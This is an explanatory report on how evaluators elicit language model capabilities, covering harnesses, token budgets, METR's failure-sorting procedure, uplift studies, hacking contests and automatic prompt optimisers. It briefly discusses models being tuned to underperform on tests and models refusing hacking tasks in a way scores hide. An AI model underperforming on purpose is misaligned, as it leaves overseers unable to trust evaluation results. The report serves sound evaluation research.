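# Manual and automated elicitation of language model capabilities in evaluations

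## What it means to elicit a capability

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as whether it can repair faulty software or break into a computer network. This report covers language models, which read and write text and which people now often run as agents that take many actions in a row. Elicitation is the work testers do to get a trained model's best performance on such a test. They may reword the instructions, add tools, allow more time or train the model a little further. In manual elicitation, people write these changes, read the results and decide what to try next. In automated elicitation, an algorithm or an AI agent proposes the changes, scores them and keeps the best.

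A model's score depends heavily on how it is tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reported results for one model under two protocols, which are the sets of conditions testers fix when they run a model. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% under the first protocol at a cost of about $26,000, and 98.6% under the second at about $17,000. At low effort, it scored 17.5% under the first and 98.0% under the second.

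The difference lay in the harness, the code around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control flow (many sources call it a scaffold). ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its "Provider Adapter" harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had already run into the problem with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes that model's low score to the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every move, with part of the record missing. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

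ARC Prize keeps both Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness and its 98.6% with the adapter because they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so the comparison is fair, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model plays with the memory features its maker designed for it. Even 98.6% is a poor guide to the most Astra could do at this kind of game, because a score so close to 100% mostly reflects the limit of the games' difficulty.

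### Capability and propensity

"Capability" is hard to define. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat the question as a philosophical problem in its own right. Most evaluators use a rougher distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do (its propensities).

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the contrast into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard model from the theory of human testing:

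P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the difference between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity is within a certain range. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5), so a reckless model and an overcautious one both choose wrongly, though both may be able to calculate the expected values.

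A low score can mean that a model lacks a skill or that it has the skill but didn't use it. A model that refuses to write an exploit may or may not know how to write one. Someone measuring capability wants to get past the refusal, whereas someone studying how the product treats its users would count the refusal as the result. Cognitive scientists have long drawn a similar distinction between competence and performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that cannot answer a test in the required format but assigns the probabilities expected of a model with the skill. The line between skills and propensities is blurry in places, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* acknowledges having no precise way to draw it and uses a practical definition instead.

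### What goes into a protocol

The prompt is the text the model receives, including the task, instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the harness as the code that builds the model's context, handles its tool calls, checks its outputs and determines when to retry or stop. They treat a benchmark score as a function of both the model and the harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, the scores of six leading models spanned 4.9 percentage points under one standard harness. Changing the harness for just one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, moved its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%.

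That pattern does not hold everywhere, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar strength. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. The low estimate is very uncertain (its interval reaches 0.577), but the range is too wide to assume in advance either that the harness hardly matters or that it matters most.

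Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further, usually on far less data than the original training run. It is the most contestable elicitation method because it can teach a skill as well as uncover one.

The token budget caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write while it attempts a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts input, output and hidden reasoning tokens together, and allows between 5 and 30 million per attempt on its five main benchmarks. The paper also varies the feedback models receive. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting a model resubmit answers added 25.2 points when the testers told it whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not.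 Whether to allow such feedback depends on whether it would be available in the situation the test represents, as it would be for a burglar trying codes on a keypad but often would not be for a doctor making a diagnosis.

Finally, testers tune their prompts and harnesses on one set of tasks, the development set, and take the reported score from a held-out test set. This prevents lucky results during tuning from inflating the score. For example, if someone tries ten prompts that each have a true success rate of 50%, on 100 fresh tasks apiece, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average by luck alone. Its expected score on new tasks is still 50%. ARC Prize likewise publishes some tasks for anyone to develop on, scores leading models on a set it keeps back, and monitors the gap between scores on the two sets.

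### Capability within an effort budget

These pieces allow a definition. Write S(M, p) for the expected score of model M under protocol p, averaged over the tasks of interest and over the randomness in the model's output. Let B be an effort budget, which may cover tokens, money, working hours, expertise and training compute, and let P(B) be the set of all protocols that someone could carry out within it. Then

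C(M, B) = the maximum of S(M, p) over all p in P(B)

is the model's capability within that budget. For any single protocol p in the set,

S(M, p) ≤ C(M, B)

simply because a maximum is at least as large as each thing it is a maximum of. An honest measurement of one protocol is therefore a lower bound on the capability, give or take sampling error. The distance between the two is the elicitation gap. "Honest" carries some weight here: the inequality fails if the answers leaked into the training data, or if the tester picked the luckiest of ten runs.

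A larger budget can't lower C, because C is a maximum over protocols and every protocol that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one. A particular protocol may still do worse with a larger budget. In a secondary analysis, McFadyen and colleagues found that models working on medical questions without feedback sometimes reached a correct answer and then revised it into a worse one, which a better protocol would have prevented by stopping them earlier.

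How steeply C climbs has to be measured. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports one model's "time horizon" on hacking tasks, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to around 4 hours with 50 million, so a statement of the model's horizon is incomplete without the token budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI performance, argues more generally that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

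Nobody can compute C exactly, because P(B) contains every prompt and program that anyone could write in the time available, and testers try only a tiny part of it.

### Three things an evaluator may want to know

Evaluators who speak of measuring capability may be after quite different quantities, and a protocol that suits one can be wrong for another.

Performance as deployed is S(M, p), where p is the set-up that customers actually use. A company deciding whether to buy an AI coding assistant wants this number. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* notes that the effect of the harness belongs in the result if the test is of the deployed system, while someone who wants to know about the underlying model should test it in several harnesses. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the settings of its own products. It has an obvious interest in this advice, which raises its scores, but the advice is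 sound for predicting what its customers will get.

Performance reachable with plausible effort is C(M, B), with B set to what a realistic person or group could manage. Evaluations concerned with misuse usually target this level. The elicitation guidelines from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, target the capabilities that a plausible amount of further work on the model would make accessible. METR chose this target because thieves or insiders might modify the model, a large public will try many approaches, and a developer could have tweaked the model to fail the specific tasks in the test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the effort a motivated bad actor would put in, but treats how much elicitation is enough as an open question, because some further improvement is always possible.

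The choice of B can affect the result more than everything else. For this reason, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reported two sets of results. With a simple harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved around 33% of SWE-bench Verified, another software-repair test, while the best public harness known to use the same model reached 62.2%. The higher figure is closer to what people could achieve with the model at the time, but the lower one is easier to compare across models because the harness stayed the same.

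An upper bound is a number U that the model's performance will not exceed under stated conditions. Redwood Research's definition of a capability evaluation says the output should be an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a given deployment. In the notation above, the evaluator needs U ≥ C(M, B), but the measured score gives only a lower bound, S(M, p) ≤ C(M, B). Establishing an upper bound therefore always requires an argument in addition to the score.

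Regulation can conflate these quantities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a requirement in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers that elicitation match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. These two levels of elicitation effort could give very different scores for a product with restricted tools and a determined attacker.

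### The 2023 estimate

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., December 2023) surveyed "post-training enhancements" such as tool use, better prompting, harnesses and fine-tuning. To compare improvements across different benchmarks, it expressed each as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C₀ reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need an estimated training compute of C₁ to match that score, the gain is C₁/C₀. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools including a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some factual and mathematical benchmarks. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20.

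Most of the enhancements scored above 5 and some above 20, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The low cost worried people who think about policy, because many organisations beyond the few that could afford to train a leading model could afford to improve one, perhaps after its developer had tested it and declared it safe.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites improvements comparable to "between five and twenty times" the training compute. This range simplifies the original survey by Davidson and colleagues, in which many of the figures were lower bounds and a few ran into the thousands. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and did not have high confidence in any single figure. They also warned that an enhancement usually helps in a narrow domain, whereas extra training compute helps broadly. Two researchers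 working with the organisation SaferAI, Eli and Joel, tried to turn the survey into a trend over time and concluded that the data could not support one. The range is best read as a historical estimate, because newer models already include part of the gain. For example, one of the surveyed techniques was asking a model to think step by step, which developers now train their models to do unprompted.

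### From manual to automated

Elicitation ranges from fully manual to fully automated, and most work falls in between. Every method requires proposing changes, judging them and deciding when to stop.

| Way of working | Who or what proposes changes | Who or what judges them | Who or what decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | A person who has read the failed attempts | A person, usually with a scoring script | A person, when time or ideas run out |
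| Scripted sweep | A person lists the options and a script runs them | The scoring script | The end of the list |
| Prompt optimiser | A program, often with a language model writing the candidates | The score on development tasks | A limit that people set beforehand |
| AI agent as builder | The agent, after reading the failed attempts | The score, plus the agent's own reading | The agent, inside a limit that people set |

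A single study can combine manual and automated elicitation. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, people chose the larger budgets and wrote the prompt that invited another try, but language models marked the answers on two of the benchmarks and ended any attempt in which three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing. Zhang and colleagues list several systems that automate more of the process by searching for better harnesses. One of them, AHE, raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work.

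Even when the search is automated, people choose the metric, the development tasks, the spending limit and usually the starting prompt or harness, and those choices shape what the search finds. For example, ARC-AGI-3 scores a player partly on how few actions it takes compared with a human. A search that counted only finished games would keep slow, brute-force play that a search using the official metric would reject.

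## How people elicit capabilities by hand

Manual elicitation mostly consists of running a model on practice tasks, reading what went wrong and fixing the problems that look fixable. In March 2024, METR published guidelines that turned this routine into a procedure for testing agents. At that point METR had not yet used the procedure for a full evaluation, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses based on its experience of which failures more work tends to fix.

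### METR's procedure

Evaluators start with basic elicitation, which means training the model until it can at least follow instructions, use tools and keep working towards a goal, and then putting it in the best harness they have. At a minimum, the harness should let the model reason step by step, run commands on a computer, and handle tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). METR expects a new model to be at least as good at these basics as earlier ones. Evaluators who have several versions of the model or harness use whichever scores highest.

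They then run the model on the development set, read the failed runs and sort the causes of failure into "spurious", "real" and "tradeoff".

A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability, and a small fix removes it on almost any task. For example, a bug in the harness may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse the task on ethical grounds. When a model's habit causes the failure, METR suggests looking for two signs. The first is that an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct the mistake. The second is that the model keeps erring in the same direction, such as by always assuming that the task is easier than it is.

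A real failure is one with no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a technical concept or loses track of something it read earlier. METR counts a failure as real even if a much better harness might fix it, provided that harness would take a lot of work to build, so the name is slightly misleading.

When a failure comes from a tradeoff, it is easy to fix for the task at hand, but the fix may hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to check less would help on that task but hurt on tasks where one small mistake makes the whole attempt fail.

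During development, evaluators can work on all of these. They remove every spurious failure and make a good-faith effort to reduce the rest through training or a better harness. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or once they have dealt with the top five and new types appear in their place. They then run the test set, where they still repair spurious failures but normally leave real ones alone. They must decide during development whether to patch tradeoffs everywhere or accept whatever remains.

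At this stage, METR allows evaluators to fix the problem and rerun the task, correct it midway and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Counting the run as a success can inflate the score, since the agent might have failed later for some other reason. Rerunning only the failures can also inflate it, because the model gets extra chances to succeed by luck. A score adjusted in these ways estimates what moderate further effort would achieve, so evaluators can no longer treat it as a lower bound on capability.

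METR deliberately sets a stricter standard for throwing out a suspicious success than for repairing a suspicious failure, because a developer who wanted a low score could otherwise declare inconvenient successes invalid. It also lists warning signs. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that evaluators tuned too closely to the practice tasks. Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task may mean that its instructions are ambiguous or that something keeps crashing. The procedure ends with a report and a set of declarations by the evaluators.

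### Sorting one failed run

Suppose an agent has to estimate how much a fertiliser raised wheat yields, with a margin of error, from a table on a website. The table has ten measurements from each of six fields. The agent first says that it cannot use the internet, and starts only after an automatic message prompts it to continue. Its browsing tool then merges two columns, and the agent guesses which numbers belong in which. It calculates the average without using a tool and makes a mistake. It also treats the sixty measurements as if each came from a separate field, which makes its margin of error too small. It submits the answer without checking it, with 80% of its token budget left, and the scoring program marks it wrong.

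| What went wrong | Category | Reason | What evaluators do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent says it has no internet access | Spurious | One line in the prompt would correct this on every task | Fix it and rerun |
| The browsing tool garbles the table | Tradeoff | Special code for this website would not help with others | Patch it only if they chose to patch such failures during development |
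| The agent does arithmetic in its head | Tradeoff | Code is better here, but a rule to use code for everything would waste effort elsewhere | The same |
| The agent treats related measurements as independent | Real | It has misunderstood the statistics | Leave it |
| The agent submits without checking | Spurious | The harness can show the remaining budget and ask for a check | Fix it and rerun |

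METR advises against treating faults like the browsing one as spurious, even though it looks like an ordinary bug, because evaluators could keep adding special cases for individual websites until the harness fitted only their own tasks.

If the agent makes the same statistical mistake on the rerun, the run counts as a failure. But if it identifies the mistake when the harness prompts it to check its work, the failure that looked real resulted at least partly from the spurious one. Evaluators often can't tell whether a failure is real or spurious until they have tried the fix. METR acknowledged that it had not tested whether its categories form natural groups.

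### Checklists

AISI's elicitation checklist treats each attempted improvement as an experiment. Researchers first establish a baseline to measure any gain against. They decide what kind of analysis to do and run a small pilot before the main study. They also guard against leakage, where information about the test tasks gets into development.

The checklist also covers what AISI calls craftsmanship. Researchers look for egregious failures and fix them, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try known prompting techniques until none seems likely to improve results further. They report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. A record of failures also lets readers see how many variants the researchers tried to get the final score.

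In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, published more specific advice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends setting aside two to five tasks for free experimentation, then using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It also advises evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, and to compare early results with published scores for the same model, because a company hosting the model may be running a degraded version.

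When a benchmark is small, the split leaves too few tasks for a precise final score. A set of 100 tasks would leave about 25 for the final score, and if a model succeeds half the time, the standard error on 25 tasks is 10 percentage points. Many worthwhile improvements would be too small to detect. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks in each set usually matters more.

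### How much METR's tuning added in 2024

In 2024, METR also tried to measure how much this kind of elicitation improves performance. Its agents attempted 195 tasks in programming, system administration, question answering and similar work, with up to 500,000 tokens per task. Nobody had used these tasks to develop the agents. METR first compared successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple harness, to see how much OpenAI's post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant) had improved performance. It then kept the last version and improved the harness.

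The raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version on 30%. METR puts the gain at 26 points, roughly as much as its best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR then raised the score from 30% to 38% through changes that included new tools for browsing and editing files, and a separate model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step.

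The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. METR gives a margin of about 6 points either way on each score, and if the two errors were independent, the margin on the difference would be about 8.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no improvement to a gain of about 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

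The experiment may have exaggerated OpenAI's contribution, because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model and chose some of the tasks because a related agent could sometimes do them. In its own attempts to improve performance, METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service and left several obvious techniques untried. The result is also old, and finished models now come with the kind of training that produced the 26-point gain.

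### General harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

By 2026 the developers were also building elaborate harnesses for their own models, including the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. METR usually tests models in two general harnesses instead. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. If the commercial harnesses were much better than these, METR's published time horizons would be too low.

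In February 2026, METR compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap shows how much a result depends on the particular data collected. A computer draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates both time horizons. It does this many times. A figure of 50.7% is almost a tie. The 14.5% means that Triframe came out ahead in roughly 85% of the samples. This favours Triframe but falls short of the usual standard for significance, which would require Codex to win fewer than about 2.5% of them. Neither percentage measures how large the difference was.

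To check whether the commercial harnesses had run out of tokens, METR gave Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed. Other doubts remain because METR tested plain GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version made for Codex that might have done better, and because its adaptation of both products for its test system was still rough. METR doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon.

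The failed runs suggest that the tie may also reflect how products like Codex are normally used. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. Programmers mostly use these products interactively and can correct an agent's mistakes, whereas METR's tests give the agent no human help.

That difference may explain much of a dispute about METR's results. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 to harnesses such as Claude Code, and criticises METR for leaving them out. A commenter from METR's side replied that METR had tested two such products. Harnesses could have transformed the work of programmers who supervise their agents while adding little to the length of the tasks an agent can finish alone.

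Harnesses do not always score the same. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on a benchmark of web research and file-reading questions. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best harness beat the worst by 28 points, or by 14 if runs that crashed from a software fault count as failures. Some of the gap may come from tools, since the simple ReAct harness had a different web tool from the other two. All the models also ran with their reasoning mode off, so a harness that forces them to plan may have helped more than usual.

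### Elicitation by competition

An evaluator can offer a prize and let many teams try to elicit a model's capabilities, instead of relying on one team. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two such attempts by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the offensive capabilities of AI. Both used "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into systems or decipher files to find hidden strings of text.

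For the first contest, in March 2025, Palisade offered a $7,500 prize pool. Human and AI teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Palisade had aimed to make the challenges hard enough that its own earlier agent would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The best AI agent finished 20th of 403 registered teams, though only 158 teams solved any challenges.

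The agents that solved 19 of the 20 challenges took very different amounts of work to build. The developers of the winner, CAI, had spent about 500 hours on its harness. Another entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing agents, and Palisade itself solved 19 with an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code and a prompt about capture-the-flag contests. Because so many agents were one challenge short of a perfect score, the contest could not show whether the 500 hours of work had made CAI more capable.

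The competition did show that outsiders could beat the organiser's expectations at little cost to the organiser. *CAI* (2025), the winning team's paper, reports a prize of $750, or $1.50 per hour of development. It also reports minimal human supervision of the agent, so the result was not quite the fully autonomous performance that Palisade advertised.

The second contest began five days after the first ended and was much harder. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished 859th among more than 8,000 teams. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to an outside machine, and Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade had not designed its harness for that. Anyone who saw only this result would have underestimated Palisade's Claude Code agent, which had tied for the most challenges solved in the first contest.

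Competition protects against one team's blind spots only if enough teams enter. Palisade invited nine security start-ups to the first contest, but none accepted, and only two teams entered AI agents in the second.

### Testing people and models together

A human uplift study tests a person and a model together, unlike all the work described so far, in which experts prepare a model that then takes the test largely by itself. One group of people attempts a task with the model's help, another group uses ordinary resources such as internet search, and researchers compare the results.

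Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing the model alone as well. If H is the score of people alone, A the score of the model alone and T the score of the two together, then

uplift = T / H

synergy = T / max(H, A)

Uplift above 1 means the model helped. Synergy above 1 means the person and the model did better together than either did alone.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured all three. They gave 57 people without biology expertise problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for those with only the internet and a little over 17% for those with access to AI models. The paper's headline figure, that people with access to models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds.

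On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 0.104 without models and 0.413 with them, while the models alone averaged 0.411. Using models therefore raised novices' scores about fourfold (an uplift of about 4), but assisted novices scored about the same as the models alone (a synergy of about 1). On a molecular biology test, assisted novices scored 0.253 and the models alone 0.492, so synergy was about 0.5, and novices were getting roughly half of what the models could do. Assisted novices beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, but some participants had found its questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

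A low score in an uplift study can reflect the user's lack of skill with the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) raises this possibility about a large randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Access to models helped novices with cell culture and helped them get further through experimental procedures, even where it did not raise the number who finished. The trial may understate how much models would help someone proficient at using them. For an untrained person, benchmarks may overstate the benefit.

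The AI Security Institute calls uplift studies the gold standard for measuring how useful a model is as a science assistant. These studies measure what a particular kind of person can do with the model. But they can take weeks, and the institute considers labour-intensive evaluations impractical for every new model. Results from novices are also weak evidence of what an expert could get from the same model.

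### What human judgement adds

People contribute most clearly by diagnosing why models fail. The AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviews 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks by nine models. Researchers read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noticed that some models were refusing to take part. They then wrote programs to count the refusals. One model had refused in about 30% of its attempts, mostly by submitting an apology as its answer. The scores did not distinguish these refusals from attempts in which the model tried and failed.

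People can also notice that a task or its scoring is broken. When METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own harnesses, it read the runs in which the commercial harnesses did much worse. It found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored them. Without that check, METR would have mistaken a formatting problem for a difference between harnesses.

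The evidence that domain knowledge helps is weaker. The entrant who spent 17 hours on Palisade's first contest used some of that time to stop the model from guessing flags based on their likely meaning and to recommend suitable security tools. Someone who knows these contests would give such advice, but the off-the-shelf Claude Code agent solved just as many challenges, so the result cannot show how much the advice helped.

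### What limits manual work

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation of about 1,000 test runs could in theory finish in a day, but it takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need fixing and several people review any run that may have involved cheating. As of May 2026, METR had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it cites limited capacity as a general reason for such gaps. Effort varies between models. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models in its original time-horizon study and less on the others.

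With so little time, people try few variants, and they can guess wrong about which ones will work. Before running the experiment on GAIA, Starace predicted that the more capable models would depend less on their harness, and that planning first would help most on tasks involving files. The results contradicted both predictions. An evaluator with time for only one harness could easily have picked the wrong one, which is one reason to have software search through many more.

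Different evaluators can also get very different results from similar models. Petrov and Volkov cite a hacking benchmark on which earlier work had reported success rates of up to 40%. A Palisade team reached 92% on it with GPT-4o after five weeks of elicitation. Copying a known design is also unreliable. When METR tried two popular open-source agents in 2024, both did noticeably worse than METR's own simple harness with the same model.

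Finally, evaluators often reuse methods from one model to another. In the 2024 experiment, METR developed most of its techniques on GPT-4 and reused them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it acknowledged that the weaker model might have done better with equal attention. METR built the Triframe harness for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and now considers it suited to reasoning models in general. Yet its preliminary measurements suggest that GPT-5 does better in Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 does better in plain ReAct, so an evaluator who used only one of these harnesses would have underrated one of the two models.

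## How software searches for better prompts

A prompt optimiser is a program that tries many versions of a prompt and keeps whichever scores best. It may change the instructions and any worked examples, but it leaves the model, the tools and the token budget alone. Write f(M, p, d) for the score that model M gets on task d with prompt p, and D for the development set. The optimiser looks for

p* = the prompt p with the highest average of f(M, p, d) over the tasks d in D

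There are far too many possible prompts to test them all, so the program returns the best one it tried. The score to report is that prompt's score on the held-out test set.

### The loop

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical search. The program splits the development set into training tasks and validation tasks. It runs the current prompt on the training tasks, collects the wrong answers, and sends them with the prompt to a language model, which writes several revised prompts. The program scores these on the validation tasks, keeps the best, and repeats the process, for up to three rounds in that study. It runs only the final prompt on the test set.

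Suppose the task is to read a customer's email and give the delivery date the customer wants. The development set has 20 training emails and 20 validation emails, and the program may run two rounds with two new prompts in each.

| Round | Prompt | Correct on 20 validation emails | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "Give the delivery date." | 8 | Starting point |
| 1 | A: the same, plus "Write it as year-month-day." | 14 | Keep |
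| 1 | B: the same, plus "Be very careful." | 7 | Drop |
| 2 | C: prompt A, plus "Ignore the order date. Count 'next Friday' from the date of the email." | 17 | Keep |
| 2 | D: prompt A, plus one worked example | 15 | Drop |

In the first round, most of the wrong answers on the training emails have the right date in the wrong format, and prompt A fixes that. The model still sometimes copies the date of the order or can't tell which day "next Friday" is, so the second round produces prompt C. The program returns C with a score of 85%. C will probably do a little worse on new emails, since it may have been selected partly by luck.

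### What the main optimisers add

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues introduced an early method, Automatic Prompt Engineer, in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022). It mostly avoids the repetition. The method gives a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and has it suggest instructions that would produce those outputs. It collects about 50 suggestions, tests them all on a small sample of tasks, and tests the promising ones further. Zhou and colleagues also tried having the model reword the best suggestions in further rounds, but this helped only slightly.

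The next year, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added a record of earlier results to the search. Its method, OPRO, shows the proposing model the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, plus three sample questions, and asks for a better prompt. It does this eight times per step, for up to 200 steps. One run on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the questions used for the search. At step 6 it found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%. The best prompt of the run, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", came at step 107 and scored 80.2%.

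Much of the case for automating the search is that phrases can look interchangeable to a person but produce very different scores. With the same Google model, PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% on the GSM8K test set and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. A blend of the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", scored 49.4%, which would have been hard to predict without running the tests.

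*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPRO, which searches over both instructions and worked examples. To get the examples, MIPRO runs the model on training tasks and saves its working as a candidate example whenever the final answer is right, a method called bootstrapping. A language model writes candidate instructions after reading a summary of the data. Ten instructions and ten sets of examples make 100 combinations for one prompt, and 10,000 for a system with two prompts.

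MIPRO therefore uses Bayesian search. It builds a statistical model that uses the combinations tried so far to predict which others are likely to score well. It tests one of those on a small batch of tasks, updates its predictions and repeats. Periodically, it scores the leading combinations on the full training set. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that examples often brought the largest gains, though instructions mattered more on tasks with conditional rules. Most later comparisons use the MIPROv2 version.

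*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of failures. It gives a language model the full record of a few attempts, including the reasoning, the tool outputs and any written feedback, such as compiler errors. The model writes down what went wrong and revises the prompt. If the revision does better on the same few tasks, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.

GEPA also differs in how it chooses which prompt to revise next. A program that always revises the highest-scoring prompt tends to stop finding improvements, so GEPA keeps every prompt that scores best on at least one validation task and picks among them at random, favouring those that score best on more tasks. In the email example, GEPA would have kept prompt D if the model had correctly read even one email with D that it misread with C. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this rule raised scores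 by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the highest-scoring prompt.

In one of Agrawal and colleagues' tests, the model had to write a second search query after reading the results of the first. The starting prompt was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA turned it into about a page of advice, including a warning not to just rephrase the question and a suggestion to look for related people or places that the first search had missed. Across six benchmarks, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 53.0% with the starting prompts, 58.7% with MIPROv2 and 65.2% with GEPA. These gains are over very simple prompts, so we can't infer from them how GEPA would compare with a person who had worked on the prompts for a day.

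### Early comparisons with human prompts

Zhou and colleagues called their method human-level because its prompts matched or beat human-written ones on each of 24 small language tasks, such as making a word plural or naming the larger of two animals. Averaged over the middle half of the results, the automatic prompts scored 0.810 and the human-written ones 0.749.

The human prompts, however, came from college graduates rather than prompt engineers. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) collected them for *Instruction Induction*, a study of whether models can work out a task from examples. They showed the graduates five inputs with their outputs and asked for an instruction that would explain them. They discarded instructions that described the task wrongly, but their procedure did not include testing the wording on a model and revising it. The result therefore compares the best of about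 50 tested prompts with prompts that nobody had tuned.

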